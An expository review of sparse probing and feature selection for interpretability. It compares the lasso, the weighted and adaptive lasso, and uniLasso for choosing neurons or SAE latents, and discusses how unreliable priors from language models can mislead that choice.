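# Sparse Probing and Feature Selection with Unreliable Prior Knowledge in Neural Network Interpretability

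## Sparse probes and prior knowledge about features

A sparse probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a handful of a neural network's internal quantities. The concept might be whether a text is in French or whether a name belongs to a politician. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, fit sparse probes because the few quantities a probe uses suggest where in the network the concept is represented. But a network can have a million candidate quantities while a researcher has only a hundred labelled examples, so many different small sets of candidates fit the examples about equally well.

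Prior knowledge about which candidate features are relevant can narrow the choice, but it can also lead to a worse choice if it is wrong or only repeats information that came from the network under study. A researcher can use the data alone, build the prior knowledge into the fit, estimate from the data how far to trust it, or use it only to sort the candidates into groups. Most of the theory behind these options comes from statistics, where the candidates are typically genes or clinical measurements, and researchers have tried only some of it on neural networks.

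### Neurons, latents and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A neuron is one position in such a list, usually at a point where a nonlinear function has just been applied to each number separately. Some neurons come close to representing a single property of the text. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, fitted probes for over 100 properties of text in seven language models and found neurons in the middle layers that seem to respond to a single context, such as Python code. In the early layers they found many neurons that fire for long lists of unrelated word sequences. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network that has to represent more properties than it has neurons uses a combination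 of neurons for each property, so each neuron helps represent several.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are designed to undo this mixing. An SAE is a second network, trained to reconstruct the first network's activations by combining a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has an activation value for every input, usually zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and discourages using many latents at once. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) list latents that respond to texts about the Byzantine Empire, or to speeches that criticise Congress for inaction. However, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that poorly tuned training can leave latents that duplicate one another. A specific latent can also absorb part of a general one, which then stays at zero on inputs where it should be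 active.

The word "feature" here means one input to a probe, either a neuron or a latent, though Gurnee and colleagues use it for the property of the text that they want to predict. To fit a probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, records the features and trains a classifier, most often logistic regression, to predict the label from them. High accuracy on fresh texts suggests that one can decode the concept from the features. But a flexible enough probe can succeed by exploiting accidents of the data, so Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, in which the researcher gives the same inputs random labels and checks how much better the probe does on the real ones.

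A sparse probe uses at most k features, where k is small. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for this restriction. A probe with k = 1 picks out a single neuron, the most precise localisation possible, and a probe with little capacity is less able to pick up properties that merely tend to accompany the concept. The restriction reduces accuracy. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, fitted probes to SAE latents on 113 classification tasks and found that probes with more latents did better. They chose 16 latents for interpretability and 128 for performance.

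The probe's sparsity is separate from the SAE's. An SAE activates few latents on any one input, but thousands may fire across a dataset, and the probe's few inputs must come from among all of them. Kantamneni and colleagues mainly studied the language model Gemma-2-9B, using SAEs with about 16,000 to a million latents. Their experiments on scarce data used 2 to 1,024 training examples.

### Three meanings of "this feature matters"

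Someone who reports that a feature matters for a concept may mean that it predicts the concept. A latent does this if its average activation differs between texts with the concept and texts without it. Checking this takes little compute because each latent can be tested separately. Kantamneni and colleagues use the difference in means to select k latents before they fit a probe.

A more demanding claim is that the feature adds information given the other features. Suppose an SAE has two latents for French text that fire on the same inputs. Each predicts whether text is French, but neither adds anything once the other is in the probe. Ranking features one at a time would put both near the top, whereas a probe fitted to all features jointly can use just one. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compares these two ways of ranking neurons on data with correlated concepts. The joint ranking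 gave better probes at the smallest k, but the one-at-a-time ranking generally overtook it somewhere between five and ten neurons.

A feature can also matter in the sense that the model uses it, so changing the feature changes the model's behavior. Testing this requires an intervention such as ablation, in which the researcher removes the feature's contribution and runs the rest of the model without it. Gurnee and colleagues hoped that the small capacity of sparse probes would make them a more reliable sign of use, but more recent work on SAE latents gives reasons to doubt this.

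Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, describe a case in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical importance measure ranked one latent first among 39 candidates for the task and another 23rd. Zeroing the top latent barely changed the probability, while zeroing the 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after the fact, but their argument is general. Natural texts move a network's activations only in certain directions, so two networks could respond identically to every activation pattern that natural texts produce but differently to other patterns. Every correlation, difference in means and probe coefficient would be the same for both networks, yet an ablation could have effects of different size, or even of opposite sign. Such statistics therefore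 cannot determine an intervention's effect unless the intervention stays within the observed directions or some further assumption rules out one of the two networks.

In their experiments, the edits lay almost entirely outside the observed directions, partly because the design compared at most eleven prompts at a time. Among single-latent ablations that had any effect, the change implied by a probe coefficient had the right sign in 17 to 35 per cent of cases, compared with 91 to 97 per cent for predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to tiny changes in its activations.

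Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, reached a similar result with a probe that separates true from false statements. Of the 100 latents best aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating latents that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's True/False answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many latents they removed. Ablating latents that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random latents flipped 1 per cent. The evidence comes mainly from one model and one probe. Part of the gap arises because the probe's list ranks latents by geometric alignment, which ignores how often and how strongly they fire. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activation into account, ablating the latents they chose from the same probe flipped 17.6 per cent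 of answers.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse mismatch in vision models that count objects. Swapping some middle-layer activations between images changes the model's count, although probes recover little about the count from those activations. Barez and colleagues conclude that probing works best for generating hypotheses about what a model uses, and that interventions then have to test those hypotheses.

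### The lasso and its weighted form

With n labelled examples and p features, X is the n × p table of feature values, x_j is its column for feature j, y is the vector of labels and β is the vector of p coefficients. The support is the set of features whose true coefficients are non-zero in the model that the researcher assumes for y. A feature therefore belongs to the support if it adds information about y given the other features, and it can belong to a concept's support even if the network does not use it.

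Searching through every possible set of k features quickly becomes infeasible as p grows. The lasso is a common substitute. It chooses the β that minimises

½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ Σ|β_j|

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second charges for the absolute size of each coefficient, at a rate λ that the researcher sets. Since even a tiny coefficient incurs the charge at the full rate, many coefficients end up at exactly zero, and the features with non-zero coefficients are the selected ones. In the weighted form each feature has its own penalty factor w_j:

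½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ Σ w_j|β_j|

A feature with a high w_j is harder to select.

One special case shows exactly what the factors do. Let the features be uncorrelated and scaled to unit norm (each column is centred and its squares sum to one), and let z_j be the inner product of x_j with y, which measures how well feature j predicts the label by itself. The objective then splits into p separate problems: for each feature, minimise ½β_j² − z_jβ_j + λw_j|β_j|. For positive β_j the slope of this expression is β_j − z_j + λw_j, which reaches zero at β_j = z_j − λw_j. If that number is not positive, and the mirror-image calculation for negative β_j fails as well, the minimum sits at zero. Together these cases give the thresholding rule

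β_j = sign(z_j)·max(|z_j| − λw_j, 0)

So a feature enters only if |z_j| exceeds λw_j. For example, with λ = 1.6, z₁ = 2.0, z₂ = 1.5 and both penalty factors at 1, feature 1 enters with coefficient 0.4 and feature 2 stays out. If we change the penalty factors to w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5 and keep the data the same, the thresholds become 3.2 and 0.8. Feature 1 then drops out, and feature 2 enters with coefficient 0.7.

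Prior knowledge often comes as importance scores, positive numbers v_j that are higher for features thought more relevant. The usual way to convert them to factors is w_j = v_j^(−η), which Skinner, Guo and Li (2026) state in a different notation in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*. The trust exponent η controls how strongly the scores count. At η = 0, every factor equals 1 and the prior has no effect. At η = 1, scores of 0.5 and 2 give the factors 2 and 0.5 from the example. In Bayesian terms, as *Feature-weighted elastic net* (2020) notes, the lasso solution is the most probable β when each coefficient has a Laplace prior, which is sharply peaked at zero. Raising w_j narrows the peak for feature j.

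Real probes often have more features than examples, so their features cannot all be uncorrelated as in the special case. The label is usually yes or no, so researchers replace the squared error with the logistic loss and keep the penalty. No formula gives the solution directly, but a similar threshold applies. A feature can have a zero coefficient only if |x_jᵀ(y − ŷ)| ≤ λw_j, where ŷ is the vector of probabilities that the fitted probe predicts. The left side measures how well the feature predicts whatever the rest of the probe leaves unexplained, which is the second meaning of "matters".

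A prior has the most influence when features fit the data equally well. Any split of a positive coefficient between the two identical French latents gives the same fit and, with equal penalty factors, the same penalty. If one latent has a slightly lower factor, the whole coefficient moves to it. The prior alone then determines which of the two is selected, however many examples there are.

### Where priors come from

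A doctor who sees "creatinine" on a list of predictors of kidney injury knows something about it before seeing any patient, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about a neuron identified only by a number. Human expertise about networks is mostly coarser, such as a view on which layers to search, or it depends on someone having first described what a feature responds to.

Earlier studies can help in the same coarse way. Because Gurnee and colleagues found context neurons mainly in middle layers, a researcher looking for a similar property in a new model has some reason to favour those layers. This reasoning doesn't extend to individual features, because a neuron's number in one network doesn't identify a matching neuron in another. Barez and colleagues find better support for the idea that different models share patterns of computation than that they share internal representations.

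For latents, the main source of outside knowledge is another language model. A language model first writes a label for the latent, a description based on examples that activate it. In the procedure Peng and colleagues outline, researchers show the model texts on which the latent is high and texts on which it is low, and ask what the high ones have in common. To grade the description, they have a language model mark new texts for the described concept and measure how well the marks agree with the latent's actual values. A language model then judges the labels' relevance to the task, which turns them into a prior. Kantamneni and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe the top eight latents for a task and OpenAI's o1 rank the descriptions by relevance. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", o1 ranked a latent for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment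 last. Other researchers use numerical scores. *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors* (2026) uses a prompt, written for statistical prediction tasks in general, that instructs the model to score every feature from 0.1 to 1.0, with the caution that most features may deserve low scores.

A prior can also come from the model being studied. Its activations on another dataset show which latents respond to the concept, and its gradients show which latents its output is sensitive to. Researchers can also prompt the model, or a fine-tuned copy, to describe its own activations in words. Barez and colleagues report mixed evidence for such self-descriptions. Models sometimes detect concepts that researchers have injected into their activations, but an explainer model can pass standard tests without access to the internals it is supposed to explain.

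Penalty factors can be computed from the data alone. The adaptive lasso, which *Feature-weighted elastic net* attributes to Zou (2006), first fits an ordinary regression and then gives lower penalty factors to features with larger coefficients in that fit.

### Four ways a prior fails

An uninformative prior, whose scores are unrelated to the support, can make feature selection worse. Only equal scores leave the lasso unchanged. Random scores raise the thresholds for some features and lower them for others, so the lasso drops relevant features and selects irrelevant ones by chance.

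Perhaps more often, a prior is broadly right but misleading on some features. Automated labels are prone to this error. If a label describes only what makes a latent fire most strongly, it may omit a concept of interest on which the latent fires moderately, and the latent then gets a low score and a high threshold. The opposite error occurs when a label sounds relevant but the latent fires for something narrower or broader than the label suggests.

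A prior can also be accurate for one dataset and wrong for another. Gurnee and colleagues discuss probes for whether a name belongs to a politician. If the negative examples are names of non-politicians, a feature that responds to anything political separates the classes. If they are random tokens, a feature for people in general does nearly as well. Prior scores computed in one setting will therefore point to the wrong features in the other.

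The last way a prior can fail is by not being independent of the evidence. Skinner and colleagues insist that a language model used to supply scores must not have seen the training data, because its scores would then summarise the data and could not count as prior belief. Probes can also be circular in another way, when the prior and the evidence said to confirm it both come from the model under study. Such a prior may well be accurate, but its agreement with the fitted probe is weak evidence, since a shared error would produce the same agreement.

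### Measuring the quality of a prior

Skinner and colleagues propose two measures of how well a set of scores matches the support. Let γ_j be 1 if feature j is in the support and 0 otherwise. For the ℓ1 agreement, rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, take the absolute gap between each rescaled score and γ_j, and subtract the average gap from 1:

ℓ1 agreement = 1 − (1/p) Σ |(v_j − min v)/(max v − min v) − γ_j|

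Suppose there are five features, the first two make up the support, and a language model has scored all five from 1 to 5.

| Feature | γ_j | Score v_j | Rescaled score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 1.5, so the ℓ1 agreement is 1 − 1.5/5 = 0.7.

The pairwise agreement looks only at order. For every ordered pair of features (i, j), ask whether γ_i > γ_j and whether v_i > v_j, and count the pairs on which the two answers differ:

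pairwise agreement = 1 − (number of differing pairs)/(p(p − 1))

Five features make 20 ordered pairs. The scores wrongly put feature 3 above feature 2, so the pairs (2, 3) and (3, 2) both count as disagreements. The scores also rank feature 1 above feature 2, and feature 3 above features 4 and 5. The features in each of these pairs are tied in the support, so this adds three more disagreements. The agreement is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Because breaking ties counts as disagreement, scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 reach only 0.8, even though they place both relevant features on top.

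Both measures equal 1 for a perfect match, and Skinner and colleagues treat an ℓ1 agreement of about 0.5 as random guessing. That baseline suits scores spread evenly over the scale, like the random scores in their simulations, but not scores that are mostly low. For example, if 20 of 1,000 features are in the support, a prior that gives a 5 to one irrelevant feature and a 1 to everything else misses every relevant feature. Yet its ℓ1 agreement and pairwise agreement are both about 0.98, because nearly all features are irrelevant and nearly all scores are low. Language models that follow an instruction to score most features low will produce similarly skewed scores, so a high agreement means little unless it is compared with that of an equally skewed prior that contains no information.

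A deeper difficulty is that both formulas require γ, the true support, which is what the researcher set out to find. Researchers know the support by construction in a simulation but not in a trained network, and Kantamneni and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for the concepts a language model uses. Skinner and colleagues suggest substituting an estimated support, but they caution that the result measures how well the prior agrees with the data, which may differ from how well it agrees with the truth. In the example with five features, if a small sample leads the researcher to select features 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 2, the ℓ1 agreement of the same scores rises from 0.7 to 0.9, because the estimated support and the prior now contain the same error. Estimates of the support are worst when examples are few, which is when a researcher most wants a prior. Ablation can't supply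 the true support either, because it tests whether the network uses a feature, and a feature can belong to the support without being used.

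## The case for choosing features from the data alone

A researcher who cannot tell how good a prior is may reasonably do without one, because with enough labels the relevant features can be identified from the data alone. In any finite sample, a latent unrelated to the concept still correlates with it slightly by chance, typically by about 1/√n for n examples, or 0.03 for 1,024 examples. Even the largest chance correlation among 16,000 irrelevant latents should be only about 0.13 if the latents are independent of one another, so a latent whose true correlation is 0.3 is easy to distinguish from them. Features that correlate with one another are harder to separate, but more data help there too. As long as examples far outnumber features and no feature is an exact combination of others, ordinary least squares estimates every coefficient with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

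Equal penalty factors also rule out every failure that comes from a prior. A misleading description cannot hide a relevant latent, because the fit does not use descriptions. The search can also find something nobody expected. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the names of particular kinds of athlete, most of those they found responded to the sport in general, but the one for ice hockey players seemed to be a neuron for Canada. Someone scoring neurons by their descriptions would probably have ranked it low for hockey. That would have been a loss if the purpose was to predict hockey players, which the neuron did well in their data, but the neuron is of little use for finding where the model represents hockey.

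Labels are plentiful for some concepts. Gurnee and colleagues had 28,084 passages from the European Parliament, each in a known language, and took grammatical labels for about 281,000 tokens from a corpus that linguists had already annotated.

### k-sparse probing

They probed Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A single layer of the largest model has 16,384 neurons, which form about 134 million pairs and more than 700 billion triples, so they could not test every set. For each combination of model, layer and concept, they first kept the 1,024 neurons whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They then used a selection rule to choose k of these, trained a new logistic regression on only those k, and scored it on held-out texts. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that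 are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that it finds).

Most of the rules score each neuron and keep the k with the highest scores. The score can be the difference in class means, the F-statistic, which compares variation between the classes with variation within them, or the mutual information between neuron and label, which also captures nonlinear relationships. It can also be the size of the neuron's coefficient in a lasso-penalized probe that uses all the neurons, which is the only one of these scores that takes the other neurons into account.

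Gurnee and colleagues added two methods that choose neurons jointly. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest coefficients, retrains on them, and repeats until k are left. This suits a sweep over many values of k. For small k they used optimal sparse probing, an exact search that can prove that no other set of k neurons has a lower training loss. The proof takes a lot of computation, so they searched only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences and limited each fit to one minute. At larger k, the search often hit the time limit. The chosen set is therefore guaranteed to be the best only among those 50 candidates on the training sample, and only when the search finished.

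The table gives the average F1 over models and concepts, taking the best layer in each case.

| Selection rule | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 4 | F1 at k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Lasso-type coefficients | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
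| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The rule that needs the least compute does as well as any at k = 1 and trails the best by less than 0.02 at k = 8. Methods that consider neurons jointly gain as k grows, presumably because they avoid filling several of the k places with neurons that carry the same information. *From Isolation to Entanglement* reports the opposite order for correlated concepts, so neither approach is better in general. Random neurons also did surprisingly well, perhaps partly because the initial filter had removed the least promising ones.

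Gurnee and colleagues learned things from the selected neurons that scores alone could not have shown. Three neurons in one early layer each respond to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separates that phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers looked at, which is an example of superposition in a working language model. A neuron for French text, by contrast, seemed to represent only that feature. Ablating it in the smallest model raised the model's prediction loss on French passages by 8 per cent, although ablating one such neuron in the largest model raised it by only 0.2 per cent. On average, larger models represented concepts with fewer neurons, but some concepts split across several more specific neurons. Other concepts could not be identified from a small set of neurons. A probe for false statements needed about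 1,024 neurons to reach 90 per cent accuracy, and the researchers suspected that it was detecting the model's response to an unexpected ending.

Beliefs can still enter through the choice of examples. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for detecting the titles of scientific papers, but titles made up less than half of its activations, and most of the rest were on section headings. The score did not reflect this because titles are rare and the negative examples were random tokens. The sparsity limit is also a belief, and selecting the smallest adequate set will leave out important neurons that duplicate ones already chosen. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the selected neurons and searching again to find the rest.

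### Ranking latents by the difference in means

Researchers who probe SAE latents mostly use the cheapest of these rules. Let a_ij be the activation of latent j on text i, T₁ the set of training texts with the concept and T₀ the set without it. The score of latent j is

d_j = | (1/|T₁|) Σ_{i∈T₁} a_ij − (1/|T₀|) Σ_{i∈T₀} a_ij |

and the probe receives the k latents with the highest scores. Kantamneni and colleagues computed it from the activations at the last token of each text and then trained a logistic regression with a lasso penalty on the k survivors. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, describe the same ranking as the standard way to test whether an SAE isolates a given concept.

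The rule is closely related to the lasso. When a 0/1 label and a feature are both centred, their inner product equals (n₁n₀/n) times the difference in class means, where n₁ and n₀ count the texts in each class. This inner product is z_j in the thresholding rule for uncorrelated features. So if the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale, keeping the k largest mean differences selects exactly the features that the lasso selects at the λ that admits k of them. When features are correlated, the two methods can select different features.

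They also give different results when features have different scales, because the difference in means grows with a latent's typical activation. Suppose one latent has the value 1 on every text with the concept and 0 elsewhere, while another has the value 10 on 30 per cent of the texts with the concept and on 5 per cent of the others, and 0 on the rest. The difference in means is 2.5 for the second latent and only 1 for the first, even though the first detects the concept perfectly. Dividing by the spread within each class, as the F-statistic does, removes this bias. This made no visible difference for neurons in the table above, but it could matter in a large SAE, which may mix frequent weak latents with rare strong ones.

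### A good score from a poor ranking

Judging a ranking by the accuracy of a probe trained on its top k features can be badly misleading, as Antverg and Belinkov (2021) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They studied the 768 neurons that make up each word representation in a multilingual version of BERT, an older language model, and asked which ones carry grammatical attributes such as tense or gender. They took one ranking from the weights of a linear classifier, a second from a classifier that assumes each neuron's values follow a Gaussian distribution, and a third, which they call Probeless, from the differences in class means. They then fed each ranking to both classifiers, along with its reverse and a random order, for 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

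In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as expected. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier scored higher on randomly ordered or even reversed neurons than the linear classifier did on its own top-ranked ones, and sometimes it was the other way round. One reason was that the Gaussian classifier was comparatively good at learning random labels attached to words, so part of its accuracy on the real task came from memorising each word's label. With few neurons, the linear classifier also did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, so a classifier's own ranking is not necessarily the best one for it.

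Using the same kind of classifier for every feature ranking makes the comparison fair, and Gurnee and colleagues did this by retraining a logistic regression on each selection. But a respectable score is still weak evidence that the selected features are the right ones, since even random neurons reached 0.755 at k = 8.

Antverg and Belinkov also tested which ranking finds neurons that the model uses. They shifted a word's top-ranked neurons from the average for one attribute value towards the average for another, and counted how often the model's output kept the root word but changed the attribute. For gender in Spanish, in an early layer, this succeeded in 37 per cent of cases with the Probeless ranking, 29 per cent with the linear one and 25 per cent with the Gaussian one. This is some evidence for Probeless, the simplest of the three, although it usually had the lowest probing accuracy.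 The test may favour Probeless, though, because the intervention moves neurons along the same differences in means that Probeless ranks by.

### Choosing between correlated features

Unlike a ranking that scores features one at a time, the lasso can keep just one of several near-copies. However, Slawski, zu Castell and Tutz (2010), in *Feature Selection Guided by Structural Information*, cite Zou and Hastie's observation that the lasso tends to pick one arbitrary member of a correlated group and ignore the others.

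A short calculation shows how arbitrary the choice is. Take two features of unit norm with correlation ρ, and let only the first be relevant, with coefficient β. As λ falls, the lasso first admits the feature with the larger |z_j|. On average z₁ exceeds z₂ by β(1 − ρ). If the noise in each label has standard deviation σ, the noise in that gap has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). Dividing one by the other gives

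(β/σ)·√((1 − ρ)/2)

Suppose β/σ is 5, which would be overwhelming evidence for the first feature if it were the only candidate. At ρ = 0.98 the expression equals 0.5, and the wrong feature enters first about 31 per cent of the time. For features of unit norm, β/σ grows with √n, so cutting the error rate to about 2 per cent takes 16 times as many examples.

A supporter of choosing features from the data alone can fairly reply that, with enough examples, the method selects the right feature from a pair like this. With other patterns of correlation, it doesn't select the right feature however many examples there are.

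### The irrepresentable condition

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, found a condition that is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to select the true support as n grows. When each irrelevant feature is regressed on the relevant ones, its coefficients must sum to a number between −1 and 1. If a relevant feature has a negative effect on the label, the sum reverses the sign of its coefficient. An irrelevant feature that meets this requirement is "irrepresentable" by the relevant ones.

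In symbols, let S be the support and C = XᵀX/n the table of correlations between standardised features. Write C_SS for the part of C that covers the support, and C_jS for the correlations of feature j with the support. The condition is

|C_jS (C_SS)⁻¹ sign(β_S)| < 1 for every j outside S

(the usual statement asks for a fixed margin below 1).

Suppose a concept covers football and baseball, and y = x₁ + x₂ with no noise, where x₁ is a latent for football and x₂ is a latent for baseball. The two latents are uncorrelated and have unit norm. A third latent, x₃, responds to sport in general and has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. It adds nothing once the other two are in the probe, so it is outside the support. But the sum in the condition is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

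Suppose the lasso used only the two correct latents. The penalty would shrink each coefficient from 1 to 1 − λ and leave λx₁ + λx₂ unexplained. The inner product of x₃ with this remainder is 1.2λ. A feature's coefficient can stay at zero only if this inner product is at most λ, so the lasso must also select x₃. With λ = 0.1, the coefficients are 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07. The false coefficient shrinks as λ falls but never reaches zero, and more data would not remove it because the example has no noise.

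The difference in means does worse. It ranks x₃ first, because x₃ alone predicts the label better than any other latent alone (its inner product with y is 1.2, against 1 for each of the others). An exact search with k = 2 would choose correctly, since only the football and baseball latents together fit the label perfectly. An irrelevant latent that nearly copies one relevant latent (a correlation of 0.98) and is uncorrelated with the others does satisfy the condition, but telling the two apart takes a very large sample.

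### The adaptive lasso

The problem in the sports example arose because the penalty shrank the two relevant coefficients, which left something for x₃ to explain. *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* (Zou, 2006) recounts Fan and Li's objection that the lasso biases large coefficients towards zero. λ has to be large enough to remove the irrelevant features but small enough to leave the relevant coefficients nearly unchanged, and sometimes no single value does both.

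The adaptive lasso gets around this with two fits. The first, for instance ordinary least squares, produces a rough estimate b_j for each feature. The second is a weighted lasso with penalty factors

w_j = 1/|b_j|^γ

for some γ > 0, often 1. This is the usual conversion from scores to factors, with |b_j| as the importance score and γ as the trust exponent, except that the scores come from the data. (The exponent γ has nothing to do with the indicators γ_j that marked the support earlier.)

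Suppose two uncorrelated features of unit norm have true coefficients 3 and 0, but because of noise, least squares gives b₁ = 3.0 and b₂ = 0.8. The threshold for feature j is λw_j.

| Fit | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Lasso, λ = 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 0.47 |
| Adaptive lasso, λ = 1, γ = 1 | 0.33 | 1.25 | 2.67 | 0 |
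| Adaptive lasso, λ = 1, γ = 2 | 0.11 | 1.56 | 2.89 | 0 |

The plain lasso can drop the irrelevant feature but shrink the relevant coefficient by a third, or it can keep most of that coefficient but also select the irrelevant feature. The adaptive lasso drops the irrelevant feature and shrinks the relevant coefficient by only 0.33 or 0.11.

It can also fix the sports example. With penalty factors, x₃ stays out if 0.6w₁ + 0.6w₂ is at most w₃. Suppose a slightly noisy least squares fit gives estimates of 0.9, 1.1 and 0.1. With γ = 1, the factors are 1.11, 0.91 and 10, so the condition holds because 1.21 ≤ 10.

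Zou proved that the adaptive lasso has what statisticians call the oracle property. As *Adaptive Lasso, Transfer Lasso, and Beyond* (2023) restates it, this has two parts. The probability of selecting exactly the true support tends to 1:

P(Ŝ = S) → 1

And the estimates of the non-zero coefficients have the same limiting distribution as least squares on the true support alone:

√n(β̂_S − β_S) → N(0, σ²(C_SS)⁻¹)

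In the limit, the method does as well as someone whom an oracle had told which features matter.

The theorem assumes that the first fit is √n-consistent, meaning that its error shrinks like 1/√n. It also requires λ/√n → 0 and λn^((γ−1)/2) → ∞. Suppose the features keep a fixed average square as n grows, so that the noise in x_jᵀy is of order √n. For a relevant feature, b_j converges to a non-zero value and w_j to a constant, so the first condition makes the penalty λw_j negligible next to √n. For an irrelevant feature, b_j is of order 1/√n, so w_j is of order n^(γ/2). The ratio of penalty to noise is then of order λn^((γ−1)/2), which grows without limit under the second condition. With γ = 1, a λ that grows like n^(1/4) meets both conditions.

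### Where the guarantee stops

The oracle property holds in the limit of large samples, and in a small sample the first fit can be wrong about the features in question. In the two-feature example, suppose the true coefficient of feature 2 were 1.6 instead of 0. If the noise is symmetric, an estimate of 0.8 is equally likely under either value, so the estimate is not evidence for one over the other. At λ = 1 the first fit raises the threshold to 1.25 in both cases, so the adaptive lasso drops feature 2 even when its true coefficient is 1.6.

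Zou's proof also keeps the number of features fixed while n grows, as *Some Two-Step Procedures for Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2008) points out. A probe on latents has perhaps 100 examples and 16,000 features, so least squares has infinitely many solutions and cannot supply the b_j. *Rates of convergence of the Adaptive LASSO estimators to the Oracle distribution* (2013) notes that using least squares for the first fit requires p ≤ n, and suggests a penalised estimator instead.

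An ordinary lasso can supply the first estimate instead, but it sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and a zero estimate gives an infinite penalty factor. The second fit can therefore choose only among the features the first one kept. When p exceeds n, the lasso selects at most n features, so with 100 labels and 16,000 latents it rules out at least 15,900 before the second fit begins, including any relevant latent it dropped in favor of a near-copy. Ridge regression avoids the infinite factors because it shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero. But it spreads a coefficient across correlated features, so near-copies get similar penalty factors and the second fit is not much better able to choose between them.

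Another substitute is to regress the label on each feature separately. *Robust adaptive variable selection in ultra-high dimensional linear regression models* (2020) cites a 2008 proof that the adaptive lasso then stays consistent under "partial orthogonality" and some further conditions. Partial orthogonality restricts the correlation between relevant and irrelevant features, and *Adaptive sparse group LASSO in quantile regression* (2019) describes it as a requirement of several similar high-dimensional results. SAE latents are unlikely to meet it, because duplicated latents violate it, and so do general latents, such as the one for sport, that fire alongside specific ones.

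### Univariate-guided regression

*Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression* (Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2025) introduces uniLasso, a method built on these one-feature regressions. The first step fits a line to the label for each feature separately, then predicts each example's label from a line fitted without that example. The second step runs a lasso on these leave-one-out predictions instead of the raw features, and allows no negative coefficients. The last step multiplies each coefficient by the slope of that feature's line. A feature that increases with the label on its own therefore has either a positive coefficient or a coefficient of zero in the final model.

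The method is close to the adaptive lasso. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that it is exactly an adaptive lasso with w_j = 1/|b_j| if the second step uses ordinary predictions instead of leave-one-out ones. Here b_j is the one-feature slope, and each coefficient must have the same sign as its b_j. For uncorrelated features of unit norm, the coefficient is b_j shrunk by λ/|b_j|, as in the row for γ = 1 above.

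The leave-one-out step makes the models sparser. When a feature barely correlates with the label, removing an example shifts the fitted line away from it, so the prediction for that example tends to be below average when its label is above average, and vice versa. If the correlation is below about √(2/n), the leave-one-out predictions correlate negatively with the label, and the ban on negative coefficients usually removes the feature. This cutoff is about 0.08 for 300 examples and 0.14 for 100.

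Chatterjee and colleagues prove that uniLasso can recover the support without the irrepresentable condition. They instead require each relevant feature's coefficient to have the same sign when the feature is fitted alone as in the full model, and each irrelevant feature to have a small slope when fitted alone. The sports latent fails the second requirement because it predicts the label better on its own than either relevant latent does.

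The uniLasso paper gives a counterexample to its own method that involves signs. In it, x₂ equals x₁ plus independent noise of the same variance, and the coefficients are 1 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. The paper describes the one-feature slope of x₂ as positive, but with these numbers it is exactly zero, because the positive contribution through x₁ cancels the negative direct effect. Either way, x₂ belongs to the support, and a one-feature regression does not reveal this. The test error of uniLasso was about twice the lasso's. A concept such as "sport, but not football" could produce the same pattern in latents. Users could at least detect the problem by cross-validation, and the paper proposes a repair, which is to run a lasso on the residuals from uniLasso.

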